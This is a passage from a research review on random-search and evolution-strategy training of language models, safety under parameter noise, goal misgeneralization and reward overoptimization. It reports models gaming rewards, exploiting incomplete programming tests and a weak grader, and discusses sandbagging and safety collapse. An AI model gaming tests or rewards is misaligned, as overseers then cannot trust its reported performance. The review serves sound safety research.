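This is a prior mass, with the bell curve around the pretrained parameters $\theta$ as the prior.

With $\sigma = 0.005$, they perturbed Qwen2.5 models, an open family of language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share of perturbations that matched or beat the original model's score rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. A perturbation that made no difference to ability would match or beat the original about half the time by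 chance, so part of this trend may only mean that larger models tolerate noise better. But the share of perturbations that gained at least five points also rose with size.

The kind of pretraining matters too. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then looked for perturbations of its parameters that would let it continue a straight line. Perturbing an untrained network gave nothing useful. After training on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, some of them accurate. A network trained only on lines was already nearly perfect, so there was nothing to gain from perturbing it.

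To see whether the same perturbations did well everywhere, they ranked 500 of them on each of seven tasks and calculated

$$D = 1 - \bar\rho,$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the rankings for two tasks. If the same perturbations win every time, $D$ is 0, and if the rankings are unrelated, it is 1. $D$ rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbations are specialists, which improve one task and tend to hurt others. A value near 1 shows only that success on one task doesn't predict success on another. If gains on one task consistently came with losses on the rest, $D$ would be above 1, up to a maximum of about 1.17 for seven tasks.

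### Guessing 5,000 times and voting

They turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 perturbations, with $\sigma$ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

They compared RandOpt with evolution strategies and with PPO and GRPO, two standard gradient-based reinforcement learning methods, using the same training compute for each. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

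| Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 58.6 | 64.1 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 68.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder maths) | 24.5 | 34.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 39.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.5 | 76.3 | 77.0 | 77.2 | 75.9 |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 54.7 | 49.0 | 56.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
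| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 |

RandOpt did best on the four maths tasks and evolution strategies on the other three. The comparison favours RandOpt, because it chooses among 50 answers by vote while the other methods give one. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, another open model, voting raised PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies to about 79%, while RandOpt scored 85%. RandOpt was much weaker when it kept only the best perturbation. On models without pretraining, RandOpt scored close to zero at every size.

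Some of the improvement was only in formatting. In a separate run on GSM8K, the ensemble got 86.7% of the problems right. That score included 19.0 percentage points from problems that the original model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

Gan and Isola also considered whether the original models had been *sandbagging* (performing below their real ability), since noise can disrupt this behaviour. They think this is unlikely because RandOpt also improved a version of OLMo whose training data and methods are public and include no deliberate sandbagging.

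### Gains without changing any parameters

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès et al., 2026) reproduced the gains but found that they don't require experts hidden in parameter space. On Countdown, perturbing all of OLMo-3-7B's parameters raised its accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Perturbing any one component of the first block of layers produced at least 85% of that gain.

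Dufour and colleagues then left the parameters alone and changed the model's token scores instead. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and here it always output the highest-scoring token. They drew a random list of numbers, one per token, and added it to these scores at every step and for every question, which gave the model a slight, constant preference for some tokens over others. They drew many such lists, kept the best 50 and took a vote among the resulting answers, as in RandOpt.

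On MATH-500, this raised OLMo's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while perturbing the parameters with the same number of draws raised it to 74.7%. In a larger comparison with 5,000 draws, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 model-task combinations, and each scored higher on three of the other six.

Voting over varied answers explains much of the gain in strong models. Dufour and colleagues sampled answers from the unchanged OLMo model and took a vote, which scored 77.7% on MATH-500. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose typical answers were too unreliable for a vote to help much.

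Selection could also reward a shortcut to a higher score, as it did when Sims's search found towers that fall over. On USPTO, the random token preferences scored 42.7% and the perturbed parameters 39.4%, but the random preferences won only by choosing the most common type of reaction more often. When each type counted equally, they scored 26.7%, against 29.7% for the perturbed parameters. With a smaller Qwen model, perturbing the parameters raised accuracy to 24.9%, and the ensemble chose the most common type for 76% of the questions. Always choosing that type would have scored 31.9%.

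Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two methods with a linear approximation. If $\ell_\theta(x)$ is the list of token scores for input $x$, and $J(x)$ contains their slopes with respect to the parameters, then for small noise

$$\ell_{\theta+\sigma\epsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\,\epsilon .$$

A small change anywhere in the network therefore acts mainly by shifting the token scores. At $\sigma = 0.001$, the approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top-scoring token, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005 and without voting, so this explanation fits RandOpt's success better than their density results.

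### Pushing a model towards abilities it already has

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a different explanation. They fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to each matrix of parameters. At each layer, they split the resulting change in the model's internal state $h$ into an average over all inputs and a remainder:

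$$h^{\text{adapted}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x) = \bar{F} + \tilde{F}(x).$$

When Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part of what LoRA added, they preserved 85% of the gain across 17 tasks. They then trained just one vector per layer and added it to the model's state for every input. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. A constant vector contains no information about the particular question, so the model itself must distinguish between questions. However, LoRA also kept 61% of its gain when they removed the constant part, so its gain doesn't depend on that part alone.

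They found that these abilities appear during pretraining. After the model OLMo-2-7B had trained on nine billion tokens, the added vectors raised its accuracy at classifying text from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the model with added vectors did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until it had trained on 105 billion tokens.

On this account, a random perturbation becomes an expert when it pushes the model into the region where an ability switches on. Gröger and colleagues measured these regions by rotating and rescaling the trained vectors for nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or applying a cipher. A typical vector kept at least 90% of its effect when rotated by up to 34 degrees, and at least half when rotated by up to 50 degrees.

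They then ran a smaller random search, with 300 perturbations at several noise scales, and tested the best 20 on new examples. On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average a fifth of the selected perturbations still improved on the original. For the nine behaviours, they found experts in only eight models. In those models, behaviours with wider regions had more experts, with a correlation of 0.43. The share of cases with an expert rose from 0% in the narrowest quarter of regions to 17% in the widest quarter.

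This moderately supports the explanation. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given one, so a random push should rarely come within 50 degrees of a trained vector. But an expert only needs to improve on the original model, not match the trained vector's full effect.

If the explanation is right, the width of a behaviour's region acts as its prior mass, so random search would find an unwanted behaviour more often if its region were wider. None of the nine behaviours concerned safety, but the same method could measure the region for deceiving the user, for example.

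### Evolution strategies against reinforcement learning

RandOpt makes all its guesses around one point, while evolution strategies move that point after each round. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with PPO and GRPO on Countdown, using seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and 21.4 for the better of two versions of GRPO. The researchers used the same evolution strategies settings for every model but tuned reinforcement learning separately for each.

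The size of this advantage is uncertain because Gan and Isola got very different results for reinforcement learning on the same task. With the smallest Qwen model, PPO scored 0.3% in Qiu and colleagues' experiment and 14.8% in Gan and Isola's, while evolution strategies scored 14.4% and 14.9%. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PPO scored 42.8% in the first experiment and 9.9% in the second, while evolution strategies scored about 60% in both. The results for evolution strategies are repeatable, but those for PPO seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

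Qiu and colleagues also tested for reward hacking. They rewarded a Qwen model with seven billion parameters for giving answers as short as the shortest correct one, without checking whether its answers were right:

$$R = -\,|\text{length of answer} - \text{length of shortest correct answer}|.$$

Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL penalty for diverging from the original model was weak or absent. A stronger penalty prevented this. Models trained with evolution strategies reached similar rewards without a KL penalty and never produced nonsense. At a reward of about 0.92, their KL divergence from the original model was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for a GRPO run with a reward of 0.91.

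Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO samples each token at random, so it can sample a single nonsense symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it. Evolution strategies also favor policies that still work after small changes to their parameters, which should count against a hack that works only at one exact set of parameter values. But this preference doesn't protect against a hack that survives such changes, and evolution strategies did find the bug in Q\*bert. The experiment covered one task and one model, with four runs per setting, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how often GRPO hacked the reward.

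### Drift that the score does not control

Surprisingly, 30 perturbations per step are enough to guide a search over billions of parameters. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* points to evidence that useful changes lie in a space with far fewer dimensions than the model has parameters. If so, a single score per perturbation can be enough to guide the search.

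The other dimensions still move, however. With $n$ perturbations per step, a step size of $\alpha$ and scores rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the random part of the updates changes each parameter over $T$ steps by about

$$\alpha\sqrt{T/n}.$$

In one of Qiu and colleagues' experiments on short answers, $\alpha$ was 0.0005, $T$ was 1,000 and $n$ was 30, which gives about 0.003, the largest noise scale that RandOpt uses. A long run of evolution strategies therefore adds roughly as much random noise to every parameter as RandOpt adds in one jump, but it also moves the parameters slightly towards a better score.

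That noise could damage abilities that the score doesn't measure. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies were competitive with GRPO on Countdown but made the model steadily worse at a task it could already do. Qiu and colleagues measured low KL divergence, but they trained for a different goal and measured divergence on questions like those in training, so the two results may not conflict. The 2026 study tracked only one task besides Countdown, and it notes that more perturbations per step would reduce the noise.

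### Safety under random noise

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a score for maths or short answers doesn't measure whether they still refuse them. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) added random noise to the parameters of four popular open models and found that they stayed safe close to their original parameters, in a region it calls the *safety basin*, and became unsafe further away. The basin was wider in larger models. Outside it, the models could still write fluently, so random search can reach policies that are competent but unsafe.

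*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the safety and general ability of a Llama model with eight billion parameters. The table shows the model's average accuracy on 11 general tasks and how often it complied with harmful requests, as judged by two classifiers.

| Noise level | General accuracy | Harmful compliance (HarmBench) | Harmful compliance (Llama Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|
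| None | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| 1.5 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% |

At the highest noise level, the model lost about an eighth of its general accuracy, while harmful compliance rose by more than half on one measure and nearly tripled on the other. The noise levels are presumably in rescaled units, so they can't be compared directly with RandOpt's. Liu and colleagues also didn't select perturbations for a high score, and perturbations that score well may damage safety less.

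Noise at RandOpt's scale seems to leave a model's knowledge largely intact. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) added noise with $\sigma = 0.004$ to a large part of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy on knowledge that researchers were trying to make it forget fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, although this was a single random draw.

Targeted changes to a model's parameters damage its safety far more than random changes of the same size. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3% of the parameters made a model's safety collapse, while changing a random 3% had a negligible effect. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that switching off the neurons most important for safety raised the rate of misaligned answers by 13.3%, while switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.2%. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model stayed safe when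 its parameters moved a long way in the direction of its safety training, but only a short way in a harmful direction.

Random search moves a model's parameters very little along any direction chosen in advance. In a model with seven billion parameters, noise with $\sigma = 0.002$ moves the parameters a total distance of about 167, but typically only 0.002 along such a direction. The largest movement along it in 5,000 draws is only about 0.007. A gradient method can put all its movement into one direction, which may help explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety.

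### Adding safety to the score

Liu and colleagues tried to make safety more robust with *zeroth-order optimisation*, a relative of evolution strategies that estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly perturbed parameter settings. They first trained the Llama model on safety for 100 steps with ordinary gradients, then briefly applied zeroth-order optimisation to the layers where noise hurt safety most.

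When the model was compressed by storing its numbers in only four bits, this second stage reduced harmful compliance from 25.0% to 17.7%, as measured by Llama Guard. Under the strongest parameter noise, two measures improved by only about one percentage point, and a third got slightly worse. Training on perturbed parameters should help most against this kind of noise, so the result is only weak evidence that such training makes safety more robust.

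Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used evolution strategies to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. The reward favoured refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully. They also tested a version that pulls the parameters back towards their starting values, which should limit random drift:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,[\,u + \lambda(\theta_0 - \theta)\,],$$

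where $\Delta\theta$ is the change at each step, $u$ is the usual update direction, $\theta_0$ is the list of starting parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Plain evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with the pull | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

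The small improvement from plain evolution strategies could be due to chance. Adding the pull reduced unsafe responses by a further 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.1. This fits the idea that drift does harm, but Latif and colleagues trained each version only once and used the same language model to provide the training rewards and judge the results. GRPO used different training data and a different budget, so the comparison with it doesn't show that evolution strategies are safer.

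They also tested versions of OLMo 3 that developers had trained from the same base model by reinforcement learning with different goals. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests. After training, the rate was 10.3% for the version trained to follow instructions, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for maths and 55.7% for general tasks. Safety can evidently rise or fall a lot depending on what the score rewards.

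### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured what share of high-scoring perturbations are misaligned, but the probabilistic model of random search gives an upper limit. RandOpt keeps 1% of its draws, so on average misaligned models can be at most 100 times as common among the draws it keeps as among all draws. If one perturbation in 10,000 is misaligned, then on average at most 1% of those it keeps will be. Evolution strategies have no such limit, because they select again at every step.

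The true figure depends on how safety and the maths score are related across perturbations. If they are unrelated, as different tasks often seem to be, the selected models will be about as safe as the average perturbed model, and so probably less safe than the original. If noise that damages safety also damages maths, selecting for maths will remove many of the unsafe models. *When Thinking Backfires* gives some support for this, because switching off the neurons important for safety reduced maths accuracy by 18.2%, compared with 7.3% for random neurons. Selection could also make safety worse if a perturbation that encourages longer reasoning raises the maths score, since Latif and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave more unsafe answers when they reasoned before answering.

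An experiment could distinguish these cases by drawing 5,000 perturbations of an open model and scoring each on 200 maths problems, as RandOpt does. Researchers would then give every perturbed model, not just the best 50, the same 100 harmful requests, plus tests of honesty and chances to cheat. The models would produce 500,000 answers to the harmful requests, half as many as for the maths problems. Plotting the share of unsafe models against their maths rank would give the curve $m(x)$ in the formula for best-of-N search. That formula predicts how the risk changes with the number of draws.

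Like any sampling test, this would miss very rare failures and models that detect that they are being tested. If one perturbation in 1,000 were seriously misaligned, the whole sample would contain only about five, and the top 50 would usually contain none unless selection strongly favoured them.

Researchers could test whether the search method affects safety by comparing the selected models with models that evolution strategies and GRPO had trained to the same maths score. Random token preferences would also be a useful comparison because they produce similar gains without changing the parameters. Researchers could also repeat the experiment with the reward for short answers and count how many of the top perturbations produce nonsense. If few did, but GRPO often produced nonsense at the same reward, that would support Qiu and colleagues' claim that searching over parameters makes reward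 hacking less likely.

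## Which goal reinforcement learning finds, and what more optimisation does

In the coin game, "go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward during training, and the agents generally learned to go right. Later experiments tested how little it takes to change this result, and whether repeating the same training produces a different goal. Extra training can make the outcome worse when the reward is flawed.

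### Moving the coin

To test their agents, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random reachable spot. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so as a baseline they estimated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. Their agents reached the coin more often than that, so the agents may not have ignored it completely. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels did only 3.63% better than the baseline. Even this difference might have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

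Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go to it in the tests, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented the problem.

A small share of levels with randomly placed coins is enough to give the two policies different scores. Suppose 2% of levels have such a coin, and "go right" hits it by accident half the time. "Go right" then fails on 1% of all levels and earns an average of 9.9 instead of 10. If guess and check requires a perfect score on 1,000 levels, a "go right" policy would qualify only about one time in 23,000.

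As with memorisation, an unweighted count of policies predicts the wrong result here. Weighting policies by simplicity does better, because "go right" is simple and, once a few levels rule it out, "go to the coin" may be the simplest policy left. But this explanation came after the result, and nobody had measured the prior mass of either policy.

It is also unclear which goal counts as simplest, even within one agent. PPO, the training method in these experiments, trains an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The two learned different proxies from the same levels. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted the most reward at the right-hand wall, whether or not a coin was there. They then made the wall permeable. An actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped at the wall, but this one kept moving right and passed through all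 114 times it got there.

A proxy can also survive when it doesn't match the intended goal exactly in training. In one maze game, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large. A strong bias towards simple policies could explain this. The path of training could also explain it, if the agent first learns to head for the corner and then has little reward left to gain. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training some agents on varied cheese positions before fixing the cheese in the corner.

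Developers can automate the choice of unusual levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the current policy earns there. A policy of "go right" has high regret on levels with the coin in the middle, so training concentrates on those levels. Selecting levels only because the policy earns little there can fail, because on some levels no policy can earn much. Selecting by regret reduced goal misgeneralization, but the method can choose only from the kinds of level that the developers' program can generate.

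### Apples and shields

In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step or 200-step episodes stopped seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

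The short episodes did contain evidence about the right goal, since the agent sometimes earned points for apples and never for shields. But a policy that always preferred shields would still have done well. The agent's behaviour fell between that policy and the intended one, so comparing the prior masses of only those two goals would not have predicted it. A simplicity bias is a plausible explanation, because "collect shields" leaves out the condition about monsters. Path dependence is also plausible, since nearly every training situation strengthened the same habit.

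Continued training can sometimes correct an agent that has learned to pursue a proxy. In one tree-chopping game, trees regrow faster when more of them are left. An agent that never stopped learning became so good at chopping that it removed nearly all the trees. Its reward stayed close to zero for a long time, but it eventually learned to leave enough trees standing. In a version where trees could not regrow once they were all gone, the agent destroyed them all and could not recover.

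### The same training with another random seed

Langosco and colleagues reported that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified this maze, which cut training from 40 hours of GPU time to 40 minutes and let them train 100 agents that differed only in the random seed. The seed set the starting parameters and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, and several had no preference. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. Most agents could still navigate the maze well.

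This is because the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can find a yellow line using either channel, and it earns the same training reward either way. On a black background, about as many agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, though many had no strong preference. Guess and check would give the same split if the two ways of finding the line had equal prior mass. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its apparent preference between colour and shape.

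The original finding was therefore repeatable, but a different test showed that agents trained from different random seeds behaved differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and had each choose between the two objects in each of 11 pairs. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and they found it by looking for unusual agents. One case in 512 is consistent with a true rate from about one in 20,000 to one in 90. Someone who trained 20 agents would have a 4% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 500.

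Training 512 frontier language models to find such outliers would be too expensive, but small comparisons suggest that seeds matter there too. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a language model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning. Its measure of how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning was +0.05, −0.07 and +0.11 in the accuracy runs, and +0.08, +0.11 and +0.06 in the faithful-reasoning runs. The accuracy runs differed from each other by up to 0.18, while the averages for the two rewards differed by only about 0.05, so with a single run of each, either reward could have scored higher.

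### Training on one goal after another

Developers usually train language models in several stages, so a goal learned in an early stage might affect what a later stage produces. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with simple maze agents. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each on a second object. This gave 108 agents, which they tested on 276 pairs of objects.

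The agents' choices between objects were mostly coherent, even though they had never faced such choices in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, leaving some pairs of objects out of the calculation. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of those pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of what the yellow gem result had suggested. The features that are easiest to learn evidently depend on the network and the images. Agents also still valued the features of their first object after training on the second. When two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could leave an agent with quite different preferences.

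To explain this, Brown and Young used a model with a few hidden variables instead of the network's many parameters. During training, the variables change in whatever direction would earn more reward. In a much simplified version, the agent gives each feature a value and scores an object by adding up its features' values. Each stage raises the values of the goal's features equally until the goal scores 1.

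| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on a red cross, the agent already gives a red ring a score of 0.5, so the second stage of training changes its values less than the first did. The second stage increases the value of "red" further and adds only a little to the value of "ring". Given a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent would choose the cross, although its latest training was on rings.

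The full model predicted the agents' preferences well, including for kinds of training sequence that Brown and Young hadn't used to fit it. Their results support both simplicity and path dependence, because some features are easier to learn and the order of training matters. They trained only one agent per sequence in the main comparison, so they couldn't separate the effect of the order from that of the random seed. The results also may not apply to language models, whose goals are very different from a preference for crosses.

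### Optimising a learned reward too far

In all these games, the reward was correct. Developers of language models often use a reward model instead, which predicts what people would prefer and makes mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a search exploits those mistakes in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a vast number of judgements, so they replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model compared pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its responses with the gold model.

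The gold score first rose and then fell. They describe it in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the original language model. For best-of-N, which here means choosing among $N$ responses to a prompt, the gold score was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it was close to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The original model's gold score is zero. In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the search method.

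Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-N. The KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of responses.

| Responses | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 billion | 19.7 | 4.44 | −0.49 |

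With best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which takes about 147 responses. Choosing the best of 24 million is no better than taking the first response, and choosing the best of a billion is worse. With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it rises to 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 and returns to zero at about 55.

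Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 responses. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimising against them for longer was safer. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

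The simplest model of a noisy score, with an independent error that follows a bell curve, doesn't predict this fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding extra length after it has stopped helping.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model in KL divergence than best-of-N did for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. This is a reason for caution about Qiu and colleagues' finding that evolution strategies reached the same reward as GRPO with a smaller divergence.

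### What later work adds to the curves

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes training methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula fitted much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape.

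Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made the proxy safer to optimise, but they had no clear formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $N$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average, and the KL divergence is close to $\log N$, so a search with divergence $K$ gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. But $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses, and they provide no information about any others. Together, these limits give

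$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that any given response is relevant to the current prompt. Optimising much beyond $K = \log(pM)$ can't bring much more true improvement, and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-N reached rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This quantity grew by only 40% as the number of comparisons grew 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted nearly as well, and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy.

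This is a striking success for a model of random draws, but the experiments only selected or reweighted responses from the original language model. Reinforcement learning can change the language model until it produces responses that would hardly ever have appeared in the original sample.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained the language model itself, using a weak model as the grader and a panel of three stronger models as a check. Early in training, the panel rejected about 39% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. This share rose by about 25 percentage points as training went on, similarly for three sizes of language model. However, the overall score given by the panel hardly fell, ending at most 1.81% below its best during training. The model was therefore exploiting the grader more often while still doing most of its work about as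 well.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

A smooth curve gives developers some warning before the true score collapses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found cases with much less warning. They wrote nine flawed rewards for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game, and trained networks of different sizes on them. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as the networks grew, and in four of these behaviour changed abruptly at a particular size.

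In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway. The developers wanted short journeys, but the reward was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to join the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

Suppose the reward is the average speed of all cars, and there are 20 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it joins, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stays stopped, the other 20 travel at 25, and the average including the stationary car is 23.8. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though one driver never reaches their destination. A hesitant attempt to join might earn less than either option, in which case a gradual change from joining to stopping would first lower the reward.

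In the best-of-N example with two classes of policy, an individual search also switches suddenly when it first finds a misaligned policy with a higher score, but across many searches the probability of having switched rises smoothly with the number of draws. Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, which changes both the available policies and how well the search can find them, so a formula based on a fixed prior doesn't directly apply.

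In the Atari game, more training had a similar effect to a larger network. The true reward rose at first, then fell while the flawed reward kept improving. Giving the traffic policy finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the flawed reward stayed about the same. But greater ability did not always lower the true reward. When the Atari agent was rewarded for surviving without shooting, larger networks generally flew better and earned more points in the real game.

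Work on newer models has not found a consistent effect of model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked the reward less often, and so did models trained with a better reward. The lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters trained with the better reward. The study of rubrics found little difference between sizes. A larger model may be better at finding flaws in a reward, but it can also complete more tasks honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating.

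### Language models that learn to pass faulty tests

Programming tasks make it easy to compare a flawed reward with a better one. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded language models for passing an incomplete set of tests that the models could trick, and separately checked their answers with a complete set. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the model's answers were hacks, and most of the increase in hacks came in the last 60 steps.

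The researchers also questioned copies of the model saved during training about a fixed set of solutions to programming problems. The model first got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether the faulty tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit the difference. All three abilities appeared before hacking became common. Copies that scored highly on them tended to hack more later in training, even if they rarely did so at the time. Hacking increased fairly suddenly, but these questions gave an earlier warning than counting hacks did.

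Correcting the reward partway through training suppressed the hacking but did not remove the model's ability to hack. When Beigi and colleagues brought back the faulty tests, hacking quickly returned. Good behaviour under a correct reward is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave if a later reward were flawed.

Other recent experiments also link reinforcement learning with more hacking:

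- *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on an arithmetic task where they could cheat, then tested them on ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate was 3% after it had learned from example answers and 17% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% before either kind of training to 38% after both.
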